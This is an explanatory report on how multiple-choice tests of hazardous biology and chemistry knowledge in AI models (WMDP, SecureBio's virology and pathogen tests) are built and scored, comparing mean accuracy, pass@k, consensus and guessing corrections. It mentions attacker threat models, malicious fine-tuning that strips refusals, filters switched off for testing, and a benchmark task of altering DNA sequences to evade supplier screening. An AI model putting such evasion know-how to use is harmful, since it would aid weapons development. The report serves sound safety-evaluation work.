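# Multiple attempts on multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge

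## How multiple-choice hazard tests are built and scored

Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge measure how much an AI language model knows about the biology and chemistry behind weapons. AI developers run them before releasing a model, outside evaluators also run them, and the scores appear in the safety reports that accompany a release. A computer checks the model's choice on each question against an answer key. Interpreting the result is harder because a language model's output is partly random. A model that answers the same question ten times may pick the right option seven times, or once. A tester with ten answers to every question needs a rule for combining them into one score, and on questions with four options, the choice of rule alone can change the score by tens of percentage points.

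Developers rely heavily on tests of this kind in their assessments. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed published safety reports and found that automatically graded question sets make up around 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers these tests valuable because no other type of evaluation allows an easy numerical comparison over time and between developers.

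### Why developers test for the worst case

The worry behind the tests is that a model could give an attacker expertise that normally takes years to acquire. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, includes a sample threat model in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to synthesise a Tier 1 Select Agent, a pathogen or toxin in the most tightly controlled US category. The main barrier for such a group is laboratory technique, so a model that gives PhD-level advice on technique would be a concern, and it makes sense to test models with questions about failed experiments. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a programming model that anyone can download and run, lists two outcomes to guard against. The first is medium-impact biological and chemical weapons in the hands of people with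 low or moderate skill, and the second is high-impact biological weapons in the hands of skilled people.

Testers try to measure a model's worst-case knowledge, meaning the most hazardous knowledge that a determined and competent user could draw from it. The model's typical answer may fall well short of that, because someone who wants a dangerous protocol can reword a request, repeat it and throw away the bad answers. They need only one good answer, provided they can tell which one it is, and that condition matters a great deal for multiple choice.

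Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Meta's team allowed every model up to 65,536 tokens of output (a token is a word or a fragment of one) so that long reasoning wouldn't be cut off. It also tried a range of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and reported the best result for each area. On the text-only biology and chemistry tests, Meta's own model did best with no system prompt. The team did not try malicious fine-tuning, in which a user retrains the model to remove its refusals or sharpen its harmful abilities, because it assumed a malicious user who is not an expert in language models. An attacker with that expertise might get more out of the model than Meta did.

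### The WMDP benchmark

The more directly a public test asks about weapons, the more it resembles a manual for making them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that asks about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. In biology, for instance, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses. In chemistry, a single topic such as synthesis ranges from harmless to very sensitive, so the questions sit near the boundary. In cybersecurity, the questions cover components of a cyberweapon, which needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection.

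Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions by starting from threat models and working out what an attacker would need to know at each stage. The biology questions follow an attack from the initial idea through designing, building and testing an agent. They cover the history of bioweapons and reverse genetics, the reconstruction of viruses from genetic material. The chemistry questions follow the steps from buying ingredients through synthesis and purification to transport and release. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two further experts judged whether each biology or chemistry question revealed sensitive information.

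The test's developers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private set, which they used to check whether the public questions are a good proxy for the sensitive ones. Two open models scored about the same on both sets, before and after a procedure to erase hazardous knowledge. This gives some support for the proxy, but the check covered only one subject and two models that are small by present standards.

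Every WMDP question is single-select, with four options and one right answer. The versions now in use have 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, according to Meta. Li and colleagues list 1,520 and 412, out of 4,157 in all, while *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) puts the total at 3,668. Not all the questions are closely related to weapons. Of the 412 chemistry questions, 130 cover general knowledge, 78 cover synthesis and 65 cover deployment. In Meta's report, four openly available models scored between 78.1 and 86.4 percent on the biology part and between 64.6 and 76.5 percent on the chemistry part.

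Such a percentage can understate what a model knows. In the chemistry paper just mentioned, GPT-4 scored 69 percent on WMDP's chemistry questions. The same model scored 43 percent inside SciGuard, a protective system, where it was instructed to pick an option at random whenever a question might involve dangerous information.

### SecureBio's laboratory tests

WMDP tends to test knowledge that exists in writing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure the practical know-how that researchers pick up from colleagues. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes a typical item, in which the model receives a scenario from a virology laboratory, with the necessary information, and has to work out which factors matter and which to change.

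According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who wrote it, and SecureBio then dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of the remaining 322 questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. The test covers methods with both beneficial and harmful uses. It leaves out general cell and molecular biology, along with a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their specialties.

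Two text-only tests follow the same design. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on everyday laboratory methods, such as cutting DNA with enzymes or getting bacteria to take up new genes. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on practical work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, including poxviruses and immune-evasive influenza viruses. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes both tests as non-public, which should make the questions less likely to end up in a model's training data.

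SecureBio's usual format differs from WMDP's. In a multiple-response question the model sees a list of statements and must select all the true ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another openly available model, gives the length of the list as four to ten statements for both VCT and MBCT, and sets out the scoring rule for all three tests. If $S_i$ is the set of true statements in question $i$ and $\hat{S}_i$ the set that the model selects, then

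$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{S}_i = S_i],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has six statements, A to F, and the true ones are A, C and F. Selecting A and C earns nothing, and neither does selecting A, C, E and F. This leaves a guesser with far worse odds than four options do.

A VCT score is hard to interpret without knowing the test's format and version. SecureBio says the questions also work as open-ended ones, and there is a single-select edition. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares safety reports for three models from spring 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports used some variation of VCT, including single-select and multiple-response forms. The questions also differ between versions.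 Reflection AI tested its model on a July 2026 release with 279 questions, 107 of them text only, whereas Meta used the older set of 101 text-only questions.

Refusals also make scores harder to compare. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's biological content filters switched off, and they refused only 0.1 percent of HPCT attempts. Opus 4 had refused more than 90 percent of that test. For such cases SecureBio reports a refusal-corrected score, calculated only on the questions the model answered. This avoids treating a refusal as a lack of knowledge, but the answered questions may be easier or harder than the rest, and two corrected scores can cover different sets of questions. On these three benchmarks, Reflection AI instead marked every response that didn't match the key as wrong, whatever the reason.

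### Two ways to read an answer

A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing a sentence. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tester supplies the question and the four options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and looks at the probabilities of the four labels A, B, C and D. The label with the highest probability counts as the model's choice:

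$$\hat{y} = \underset{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}}{\arg\max}\ \log p(\ell \mid x),$$

with $x$ standing for the whole prompt. Li and colleagues scored WMDP in this way, and Reflection AI did the same for its 408 chemistry questions.

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.60, A and C 0.08 each, and D 0.04, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens that aren't answer labels. Dividing each label's probability by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.75 for B, 0.10 for A, 0.10 for C and 0.05 for D. These four numbers are the answer distribution, which gives the probability that the model picks each option when asked the question repeatedly. Taking the most probable label as the answer requires a single pass through the model and always produces one of the four labels, so refusals and garbled replies cannot occur. It also discards most of the distribution, since B as the top answer counts the same at 0.75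 as at 0.26.

The other way is to let the model write its answer and then extract the choice from the text. If the model writes a label straight away, many repeated attempts at the neutral sampling temperature of 1 (temperature sets how widely a model's random choices spread) will reproduce the same shares, about three quarters of them B. If it reasons first, the distribution can change. The working differs from attempt to attempt, and each line of reasoning $r$ leads to an answer with its own probability, so that

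$$p(\ell \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(\ell \mid x, r).$$

Testers can't add up the probabilities of every possible line of reasoning, so they estimate the distribution of answers by counting. If 20 attempts give B 17 times, C twice and A once, the estimated probabilities are 0.85 for B, 0.10 for C, 0.05 for A and 0 for D.

Whether a single pass or a written answer comes closer to the worst case depends on the model. A single pass leaves no room to reason, so it may understate the knowledge of a model trained to reason at length, such as Reflection AI's Beam, which scored 62.4 percent on WMDP's chemistry questions in a single pass. Written answers allow reasoning, but formatting errors can look like gaps in knowledge unless testers correct for them. Meta found that two of its four models occasionally put their multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, and used another language model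 to extract the intended choice before scoring. Reflection AI had a smaller problem with its prompt for the SecureBio tests, which asked for a reply in the form "ANSWER: $LETTERS". Some models copied the dollar sign literally, and the scoring software treated their clear answers as missing until the team removed the sign.

### From answers to scores

Once a model has made several attempts at each question, an attempt being one independent answer to one question, the tester can summarise them in different ways. The number of attempts per question is $k$. Here are five attempts at each of four questions:

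| Question | Right option | Five attempts | Attempts right | At least one right | Most frequent answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B B B B B | 5 | yes | yes |
| 2 | A | A C A A D | 3 | yes | yes |
| 3 | D | B B D B B | 1 | yes | no |
| 4 | C | A A B A A | 0 | no | no |

Mean accuracy is the share of all attempts that are correct, here 9 out of 20, or 45 percent. Its expected value is the same as for a single attempt per question, which many reports call pass@1, so more attempts only make the estimate less noisy. SecureBio averages over at least ten complete runs of its question tests, and Reflection AI pools three.

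Pass@k is the share of questions on which at least one of the $k$ attempts is right. The model in the table solves three questions out of four by this rule, so its pass@5 is 75 percent, and the single D on question 3 earns as much credit as the five Bs on question 1. Consensus@k is the share of questions on which the most frequent answer among the $k$ attempts is right. It comes to 2 out of 4, or 50 percent, because the model keeps returning to B on question 3 and to A on question 4. (Ties need a rule of their own, such as a random pick among the leading options.)

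The guessing floor is the expected score from blind guessing under a given question format and scoring rule. With four options and one attempt, it is 25 percent. With two attempts scored by pass@2, a guesser misses both times with probability $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$, so the floor rises to 43.75 percent.

Pass@k comes from a different kind of task than multiple-choice questions. Meta scored its hacking tests by pass@10 and its biology and chemistry tests by average accuracy. It said it chose pass@10 because hacking challenges either succeed or fail, often have several routes to a solution, and resemble real situations in which attackers can try again. Reflection AI likewise used pass@3 only for tasks whose outcome a program can check. In one, the model, Beam, had to split a DNA sequence into fragments that can be joined together again, and software tested every submission. Beam succeeded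 in 23 of 28 completed attempts (a pass@1 of 82.1 percent) and solved all ten target sequences at least once (a pass@3 of 100 percent). An attacker could run the same software, discard the failures and keep the design that works.

### A constructed 100-question test

Reports publish total scores but rarely the answer distributions behind them, which makes it hard to see what a scoring rule rewards. The test and model below are therefore made up, with round probabilities to keep the arithmetic short. The test has 100 single-select questions with four options each, and the model's attempts are independent of one another.

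| Group | Questions | Right option | Wrong options | Expected right answers in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 50 | 0.94 | 0.02 each | 47.0 |
| Unknown | 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 each | 7.5 |
| Misconception | 20 | 0.06 | one at 0.90, two at 0.02 | 1.2 |

On the known questions, the model has learned the facts but occasionally answers incorrectly. On the unknown questions, it guesses evenly among the options. On the misconception questions, it has learned something false, so it gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten.

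If $p_i$ is the probability of the right option on question $i$, the expected mean accuracy is the average of the $p_i$:

$$\frac{50 \times 0.94 + 30 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.06}{100} = \frac{47 + 7.5 + 1.2}{100} = 55.7\ \text{percent}.$$

The model knows the answer to 50 questions. It loses 3 points to slips, gains 7.5 from guesses on the unknown questions and gains 1.2 from the rare attempts that escape a misconception. Its total of 55.7 percent is a little below the 58.6 percent that the weakest model in Reflection AI's comparison reached on WMDP's chemistry questions. The single-pass reading takes only the most probable label, which removes the slips and the escapes but not the guesses. It gives 50 right answers on the known questions, none on the misconceptions and about 7.5 on the unknown ones, where the four options are equally probable and the pick is arbitrary, for a total of 57.5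 percent.

The same 55.7 percent could also come from a very different model, one that picks the right option with probability 0.557 on every question. The two models have the same mean accuracy, but ten attempts per question would distinguish them. The second model would almost never miss a question ten times in a row, while the first would keep giving the same wrong answers where it has misconceptions.

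## Why pass@k approaches 100 percent on multiple choice

Pass@k counts a question as correct if any of the $k$ attempts is right. Increasing $k$ can therefore raise the score but never lower it, even for a model that guesses at random.

### The blind guesser's score

Suppose a question has $m$ options, one of them right, and a guesser picks one uniformly at random on each attempt. A single attempt misses with probability $1 - 1/m$. The attempts are independent, so all $k$ of them miss with probability $(1 - 1/m)^k$, and the guessing floor for pass@k is

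$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k.$$

| Attempts ($k$) | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 65.1% |
| 32 | 99.99% | 96.6% |

The guesser's pass@k rises more slowly when there are more options, but it still approaches 100 percent. It passes 95 percent after 11 attempts with four options and after 29 with ten, roughly three attempts per option in both cases.

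A guesser who never repeats an option does better still, with a $k/m$ chance of finding the right one within $k$ attempts. On four options, it scores 25, 50, 75 and then 100 percent. Independent attempts can't reliably produce this pattern because the model doesn't remember its earlier answers. But letting the model try again in the same conversation after each wrong answer comes close, and at $k = 4$ the model can get full marks by trying each option in turn.

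Shuffling the options can also raise the score a model gets without knowing any answers. Testers shuffle because some models tend to choose a particular position, such as the first option. If the right options are spread evenly over the four positions and the order stays fixed, a model that always answers A gets 25 percent at any $k$. If the tester reshuffles before every attempt, the same model has a one-in-four chance each time, and its pass@10 rises to 94.4 percent.

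### Estimating pass@k from a batch of attempts

Testers often collect more attempts than the $k$ they report. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, give the standard way to use the surplus, which they credit to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on language models that write computer code. If $n$ attempts at a question include $c$ right ones, the estimate for that question is

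$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the tester averages it over all questions. The denominator counts the ways of drawing $k$ attempts from the $n$, and the numerator counts the draws that contain only wrong ones. The estimate is therefore the share of possible draws with at least one right attempt. With ten attempts, three of them right, and $k = 4$, there are 210 possible draws, of which 35 are all wrong, so the estimate is 83.3 percent.

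Putting the observed accuracy straight into the formula for independent attempts underestimates pass@k on average. With the observed accuracy of 0.3, this shortcut gives $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76.0 percent. To see the bias, take a blind guesser who makes two attempts at a four-option question and so has a true pass@2 of 43.75 percent. The guesser gets no attempt right 56.25 percent of the time, one right 37.5 percent of the time and both right 6.25 percent of the time. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for an average of 34.4 percent. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, for an average of exactly 43.75 percent.

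When $n$ equals $k$, the estimator is 1 if any attempt is right and 0 otherwise. Attempts beyond $k$ make the estimate less noisy but don't change the guessing floor, which is 94.4 percent for pass@10.

### Pass@k on the constructed test

The model knows the answers to 50 of the test's 100 questions, guesses evenly among the options on 30 and holds a misconception on 20. If the model picks the right option on question $i$ with probability $p_i$, that question adds $1 - (1 - p_i)^k$ to the expected number solved within $k$ attempts.

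| Group | $k = 1$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known (50 questions) | 47.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Unknown (30) | 7.5 | 20.5 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| Misconception (20) | 1.2 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 17.2 |
| **Model's pass@k** | **55.7%** | **74.9%** | **87.5%** | **97.2%** |
| Blind guesser | 25.0% | 68.4% | 94.4% | 99.99% |

On the questions the model knows, pass@k is close to its maximum by the fourth attempt, because a model that is right 94 percent of the time is rarely wrong four times in a row. Nearly all the growth after that comes from questions the model can't answer. Although the model knows half the test, a blind guesser overtakes it at the sixth attempt, with 82.2 percent against 80.9, and is still ahead at $k = 10$. If scores were rescaled so that blind guessing scored zero, the model's score would be negative from the sixth attempt on.

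The guesser scores higher because it spreads its answers across the options. Its chance of missing a question ten times in a row is only 5.6 percent. On a misconception question, the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer, and its chance of missing ten times is 53.9 percent. Pass@k is therefore lower for a model that is consistently wrong than for one that guesses. If the model lost its false beliefs and guessed evenly on those 20 questions, its pass@10 would rise from 87.5 to 97.2 percent, although it would have learned nothing new about biology or chemistry. A higher sampling temperature can have a similar effect by spreading the answers out.

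Real learning, by contrast, hardly raises pass@10. Suppose a new version of the model learns ten of the 30 unknown questions well enough to answer them correctly 94 percent of the time. Its mean accuracy rises by 6.9 points, from 55.7 to 62.6 percent, but its pass@10 rises by only about 0.6 points, because the old version was already likely to guess each of those questions correctly at least once in ten attempts. A developer who compared the two versions by pass@10 would probably mistake the difference for noise.

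Pass@k also depends on how a model's accuracy is distributed over the questions. The function $1 - (1-p)^k$ rises steeply with $p$ at first and then flattens, so for a given mean accuracy, pass@k is highest when the model is equally likely to be right on every question. In the constructed example, the second model has a 0.557 probability of answering each question correctly, which gives a pass@10 of 99.97 percent. The first model has the same mean accuracy but a pass@10 of 87.5 percent.

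Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, report test results that show the same effect. They gave grade-school maths problems to several versions of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. One small version solved 17.75 percent at the first attempt and 69.07 percent within eight. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, pass@8 would have been about 79 percent, so its successes must have clustered on some of the problems. Pass@k also compressed the differences between models. Two large versions trained in different ways scored 75.55 and 87.64 percent at the first attempt, but 96.29 and 96.51 percent within eight.

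### Do real models repeat their wrong answers?

The constructed model's misconceptions are strong by design, and a real model could behave more like the guesser. Ye and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that real models often don't. They asked three sizes of OLMo 2 about events after the models' release cutoff in March 2025 and sampled several answers to each question. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models were right on 33 to 44 percent of the questions, but on average they gave their most common answer to a question in 71 to 80 percent of the samples. A blind guesser's figure would fall towards 25 percent as the samples accumulated. Since less than half of the answers were right, the models must often have repeated a wrong one.

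The questions were unusually hard, because Ye and colleagues had first dropped every question that any of the three models answered correctly at least once in open-ended form. The test also covered news events, and the models were small by current standards, so the share of wrong answers that a leading model repeats on virology questions could be quite different. Still, if a model picks one wrong option in 75 percent of attempts and splits the rest equally among the other three, it picks the right one about 8 percent of the time, and pass@10 on that question is 58 percent, compared with 94.4 percent for random guessing.

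Published pass@k scores on multiple-choice questions can fall below the guessing floor without any comment in the paper. Le and colleagues used pass@8 to compare training methods, partly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Their scores range from 10.80 to 78.28 percent, while blind guessing among four options would score 90.0 percent at $k = 8$. They don't state whether the models saw the options, which a reader needs to know to interpret the scores. If the models did see them, every model scored worse than blind guessing, either because it repeated wrong answers or because the scoring software couldn't read its answers. If they didn't, the 90 percent floor doesn't apply and the scores may be reasonable.

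Le and colleagues defend pass@k on the grounds that a model can fail a hard question once and still have the latent ability to solve it, and that pass@k tests whether a correct line of reasoning exists among the model's possible outputs. This is a good argument for maths problems with open answers, where a model is unlikely to guess the right number, but it fails for questions with four lettered options. Almost any model gives each letter some probability, so the right letter is almost always among its possible outputs, and producing it after enough attempts is not evidence of latent ability.

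### When it makes sense to count any success

Besides rewarding guesses, a score that counts any success assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt. The tester can do this with the answer key, but the person whose abilities the test is meant to represent has no key. Counting any success is therefore sound only if that person could tell a right attempt from a wrong one without it.

Hacking challenges meet the condition. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string, the flag, so getting the flag shows that the attempt worked. A real intruder likewise knows when they have gotten into a machine. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) accordingly reports pass@12 on these exercises, from 16 attempts each, and on its cyber ranges, from 30 attempts per scenario. The ranges are emulated networks where the model must plan and carry out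 a whole attack.

These scores also give a lot of weight to rare successes. ChatGPT agent, an earlier system, solved a cyber-range scenario called Simple Privilege Escalation once in 30 attempts, after failing all 16 attempts in a previous round of tests. With $n = 30$, $c = 1$ and $k = 12$, the estimator above gives 40 percent. A smaller GPT-5 model solved the scenario twice, for an estimate of 65 percent. For an attacker who can try a dozen times and will know when an attempt has worked, 40 percent is a fair description of the danger, and the average success rate of 3 percent would badly understate it.

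On the same page, OpenAI instead reported pass@1, averaged over four attempts, for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which the model has to fix real faults in software projects. A computer can check each fix by running tests, much as it can check the answer to a capture-the-flag exercise. OpenAI still chose pass@1 because it didn't count the tests as part of the information the model receives. A working engineer also has to write a fix before knowing which tests it will face, so an engineer with four candidate fixes and no tests to run wouldn't know which one to keep.

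A computer can mark every answer to a multiple-choice question, but the user sees four letters and has nothing to run, so it is even harder than on SWE-bench for them to tell which answer is right. Following this logic in biology too, OpenAI's system card reports the mean and standard deviation over ten runs for SecureBio's multiple-response tests (53.7 percent, plus or minus 3.2, for GPT-5's main reasoning model on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test), although ten runs would have been enough to compute pass@10.

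Reflection AI made the same distinction when it reserved pass@3 for tasks like Beam's DNA fragment design. A design passes if it meets four programmatic checks, which cover the length and number of fragments, the overlaps between them and the exact reconstruction of the target sequence. A user could run all four without the tester's help. The checks don't show that a company would accept the order or that the fragments would join up in a laboratory, so the pass@3 of 100 percent is valid only for the computational step.

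Pass@k can saturate even on a checkable task. Eleven of the 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison solved all ten target sequences within three attempts, so pass@3 barely separates the models. Beam ranked eleventh by pass@1.

Some tasks are neither multiple choice nor fully checkable by a program. In a companion test, a model has to alter DNA sequences so that they evade DNA suppliers' screening, and a jury of three language models scores each attempt between zero and one. Beam averaged 27.9 percent over all attempts, but 51.6 percent when Reflection AI took the best of three for each sequence, which moved it from eleventh place to fifth. An attacker would benefit from the higher score only to the extent that they could identify the best attempt. The test environment included local screening tools that could check part of the result, but the jury judged whether the original sequence could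 be recovered, and a novice has no such jury.

Common practice roughly follows the same division. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a survey of models that reason at length, lists pass@k among the usual measures for maths and code, and accuracy or exact match for questions about science and common sense. Maths only partly fits the first group. Its open answers make lucky guesses rare, but a student with eight different answers and no key still can't tell which is right. Lucky guesses and the inability to pick out the right answer are separate problems, and a four-option question has both.

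### Can an attacker retry too?

A determined attacker can put the same question to a model a hundred times. A safety test should assume that they will, since testers should look for the worst case, as noted earlier. But the attacker then has to choose which of the hundred answers to act on.

Suppose the attacker reads the answers one at a time and acts on the first that seems right. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, $a$ the chance that the attacker accepts a right answer and $b$ the chance that the attacker accepts a wrong one. To keep the sums simple, suppose the attacker judges each answer afresh. However many attempts are available, the answer acted on is right with probability

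$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

If the attacker can't tell right answers from wrong ones, $a$ equals $b$ and the expression reduces to $p$, the accuracy of a single attempt, so retrying doesn't help. Unlimited attempts reach the 100 percent that pass@k approaches only if the attacker never accepts a wrong answer, which makes $b$ zero. With $p = 0.25$, an attacker who accepts right answers 90 percent of the time has a success rate of 50 percent if they accept 30 percent of wrong answers, and 75 percent if they accept 10 percent. On a misconception question, where $p = 0.06$, even the attacker who accepts 10 percent of wrong answers ends up with a right answer only 36 percent of the time.

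Retrying does help people who have some expertise, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A trained virologist may benefit greatly from a model that is right one time in four. The novice in most threat models, who has at most an undergraduate degree, is less able to judge the answers, and is also the person whose gap in knowledge the model is supposed to fill.

An attacker could also test each of the model's suggestions in the laboratory until one works. The experiments would then serve as the answer key, but each failed synthesis uses up time and materials. The number of useful attempts is therefore limited by how many experiments the attacker can run, which is probably far fewer than the number of answers a model can generate in an afternoon.

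A more serious problem for multiple choice is that someone with four candidate answers and the means to test them doesn't need a model. Testing the options in order takes 2.5 experiments on average, while following the constructed model's independent attempts on a misconception question would take nearly 17, because the model keeps repeating the same mistake. A real attacker has no such list, since the question's author wrote the options. Pass@k on lettered options therefore credits the model with narrowing the possibilities, which the test has already done.

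Testers who try several prompts and keep the best result separately for each question are scoring by pass@k, even if the report calls it something else, and the same guessing floor applies.

### Counting only soundly reasoned answers

A different repair keeps the repeated attempts and sets a higher bar for success. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose CoT-Pass@k, which counts a question as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and sound reasoning behind it. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer.)

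The CoT-Pass@k proposal came out of a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms its final answer. Earlier researchers had found that base models catch up with their trained versions on pass@k once $k$ is large enough, and concluded that the training only makes a model quicker at finding solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues replied that base models often reach right answers through faulty or incomplete reasoning, and that pass@k counts these answers as correct. They compared a model with 32 billion parameters before and after training on maths problems. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and they checked by hand that its judgments were reliable. Under CoT-Pass@k, the trained model scored higher than the base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

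Their notation makes the connection to multiple choice plain. Let $p_c$ be the probability that an attempt's reasoning is sound, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer when it is, and $\beta$ the chance of a right answer when it isn't. Then a single attempt is right with probability

$$p = p_c\,\alpha + (1 - p_c)\,\beta.$$

Pass@k depends on all of $p$, while CoT-Pass@k depends only on the first term, $p_c\,\alpha$, so for independent attempts CoT-Pass@k equals $1 - (1 - p_c\,\alpha)^k$. The value of $\beta$ may be small on an open maths problem, but blind guessing among four options already makes it 0.25. On the questions the constructed model doesn't know, $p_c$ is zero and $\beta$ is 0.25, so pass@10 is 94.4 percent and CoT-Pass@10 is zero. If the model's right answers come from sound reasoning on the questions it knows and only on those, its CoT-Pass@10 over the whole test is 50 percent,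 the share of questions it knows.

That result depends on a perfect judge. Suppose the judge wrongly approves the reasoning behind one in ten of the lucky answers. A guess on an unknown question then earns credit with a probability of 2.5 percent per attempt. Because one success is enough, the chance of a wrongly approved guess grows with each attempt, and the test score rises to 57.9 percent at ten attempts and 70.2 percent at 32. A good judge is also harder to find for hazardous biology than for competition maths. The judge has to know the subject at least as well as the model under test, and a language model that shares a misconception will approve faulty reasoning based on it.

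A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compares models trained to reason before answering with models trained on the same tasks to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning scored low both for its causal effect on the answer and for verifiability, the two groups' accuracy differed by only about 5 points on average. Where the reasoning scored high on either measure, the gap was 18 points. An attempt can therefore contain sensible reasoning that had little to do with its final choice, and a judge who reads only the text has no direct way to detect this. CoT-Pass@k could also deny credit for knowledge the model has, because many multiple-choice questions about hazardous agents test recall of a fact, and a model that remembers the fact may write no reasoning worth judging.

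## Correcting scores for guessing

Even a score from a single attempt per question includes some lucky guesses. Educational testers faced this problem with students long before anyone tested a language model. They usually corrected for it by estimating how many right answers came from luck and subtracting that number.

### The classical correction

Suppose a test-taker either knows the answer to a question or guesses evenly among all $m$ options. If $K$ is the share of questions the test-taker knows, the expected share of right answers is

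$$s = K + \frac{1-K}{m}.$$

The first term counts the known questions, and the second counts the lucky guesses on the rest. Solving for $K$ gives the chance-corrected score,

$$K = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m},$$

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect result.

An older form of the same correction, called formula scoring, subtracts $1/(m-1)$ of a point for each wrong answer on a test with $m$ options per question. With four options, a guesser gets about three answers wrong for each one right, so 30 wrong answers on a 100-question test suggest 10 lucky guesses. Subtracting those from the 70 right answers leaves 60, the same result as $(0.70 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60$.

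*Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies scoring schemes from education to 31 language models, traces the practice of counting right answers to a 1916 paper by Frederick Kelly. It traces the complaint that this practice encourages guessing to J. P. Guilford in 1936. The penalty for wrong answers was never meant to stop all guessing. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) explains that students should leave a question blank only if they would be guessing among all the options. A student who can rule out even one option gains on average by guessing.

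Language models can also be tested with an announced penalty for wrong answers. *Check The Scoreboard* let them abstain, took off $1/(m-1)$ of a point for each wrong answer, and compared the results with ordinary scoring. On MMLU, a set of four-option questions on college subjects, GPT-5 scored 93.8 percent under ordinary scoring, which the formula corrects to 91.7, and 92.0 under the announced penalty. The last two scores are close because GPT-5 rarely abstains. Command-R+, a weaker model that abstains often, scored 75.1 percent under ordinary scoring, which the formula corrects to 66.8, but only 61.8 under the penalty. It may have declined questions on which it had some useful knowledge, although the change of prompt could also have affected its answers. A tester measuring the full extent of a model's knowledge therefore does better to make the model answer every question and correct the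 score afterwards.

### What the correction changes

Reflection AI's report on its Beam model gives accuracy on WMDP's four-option chemistry questions for 13 models.

| Model | Reported accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 13 | 58.6% | 44.8% |
| Beam | 62.4% | 49.9% |
| GLM-5.3 (highest) | 78.2% | 70.9% |

If each model either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the choices, Beam would know about half the answers, though its reported score is nearly two thirds. Correcting for guessing also widens the gap between Beam and GLM-5.3 from 15.8 points to 21.

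The correction does not change the order of the models, because the formula subtracts one constant from every score and divides the result by another. The division increases the sampling error by the same factor as the gaps between models, so a difference between two models is exactly as convincing as before. With 408 questions, for example, Beam's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points before correction and 3.2 after.

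The correction is useful for comparing tests with different formats. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5 percent with four options and 55 percent with ten, and the formula corrects both scores to 50 percent. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, gives partial credit on its multi-select questions, and blind guessing earns 50 percent on them. A score of 50 percent therefore corrects to zero on those questions, but to 33.3 percent on the benchmark's four-option questions.

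Beam's own results show how much the format can matter. The model scored 62.4 percent on WMDP's chemistry questions and 48.5 percent on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which makes it look much stronger in chemistry. But someone who marks statements true or false at random gets a four-statement question on the biology test entirely right only one time in 16, and longer questions less often. The floor is at most 6.25 percent, and the corrected score lies between 45.1 and 48.5 percent, close to the 49.9 for chemistry. (The biology test also gives no credit for partial knowledge, so even the corrected scores aren't fully comparable.)

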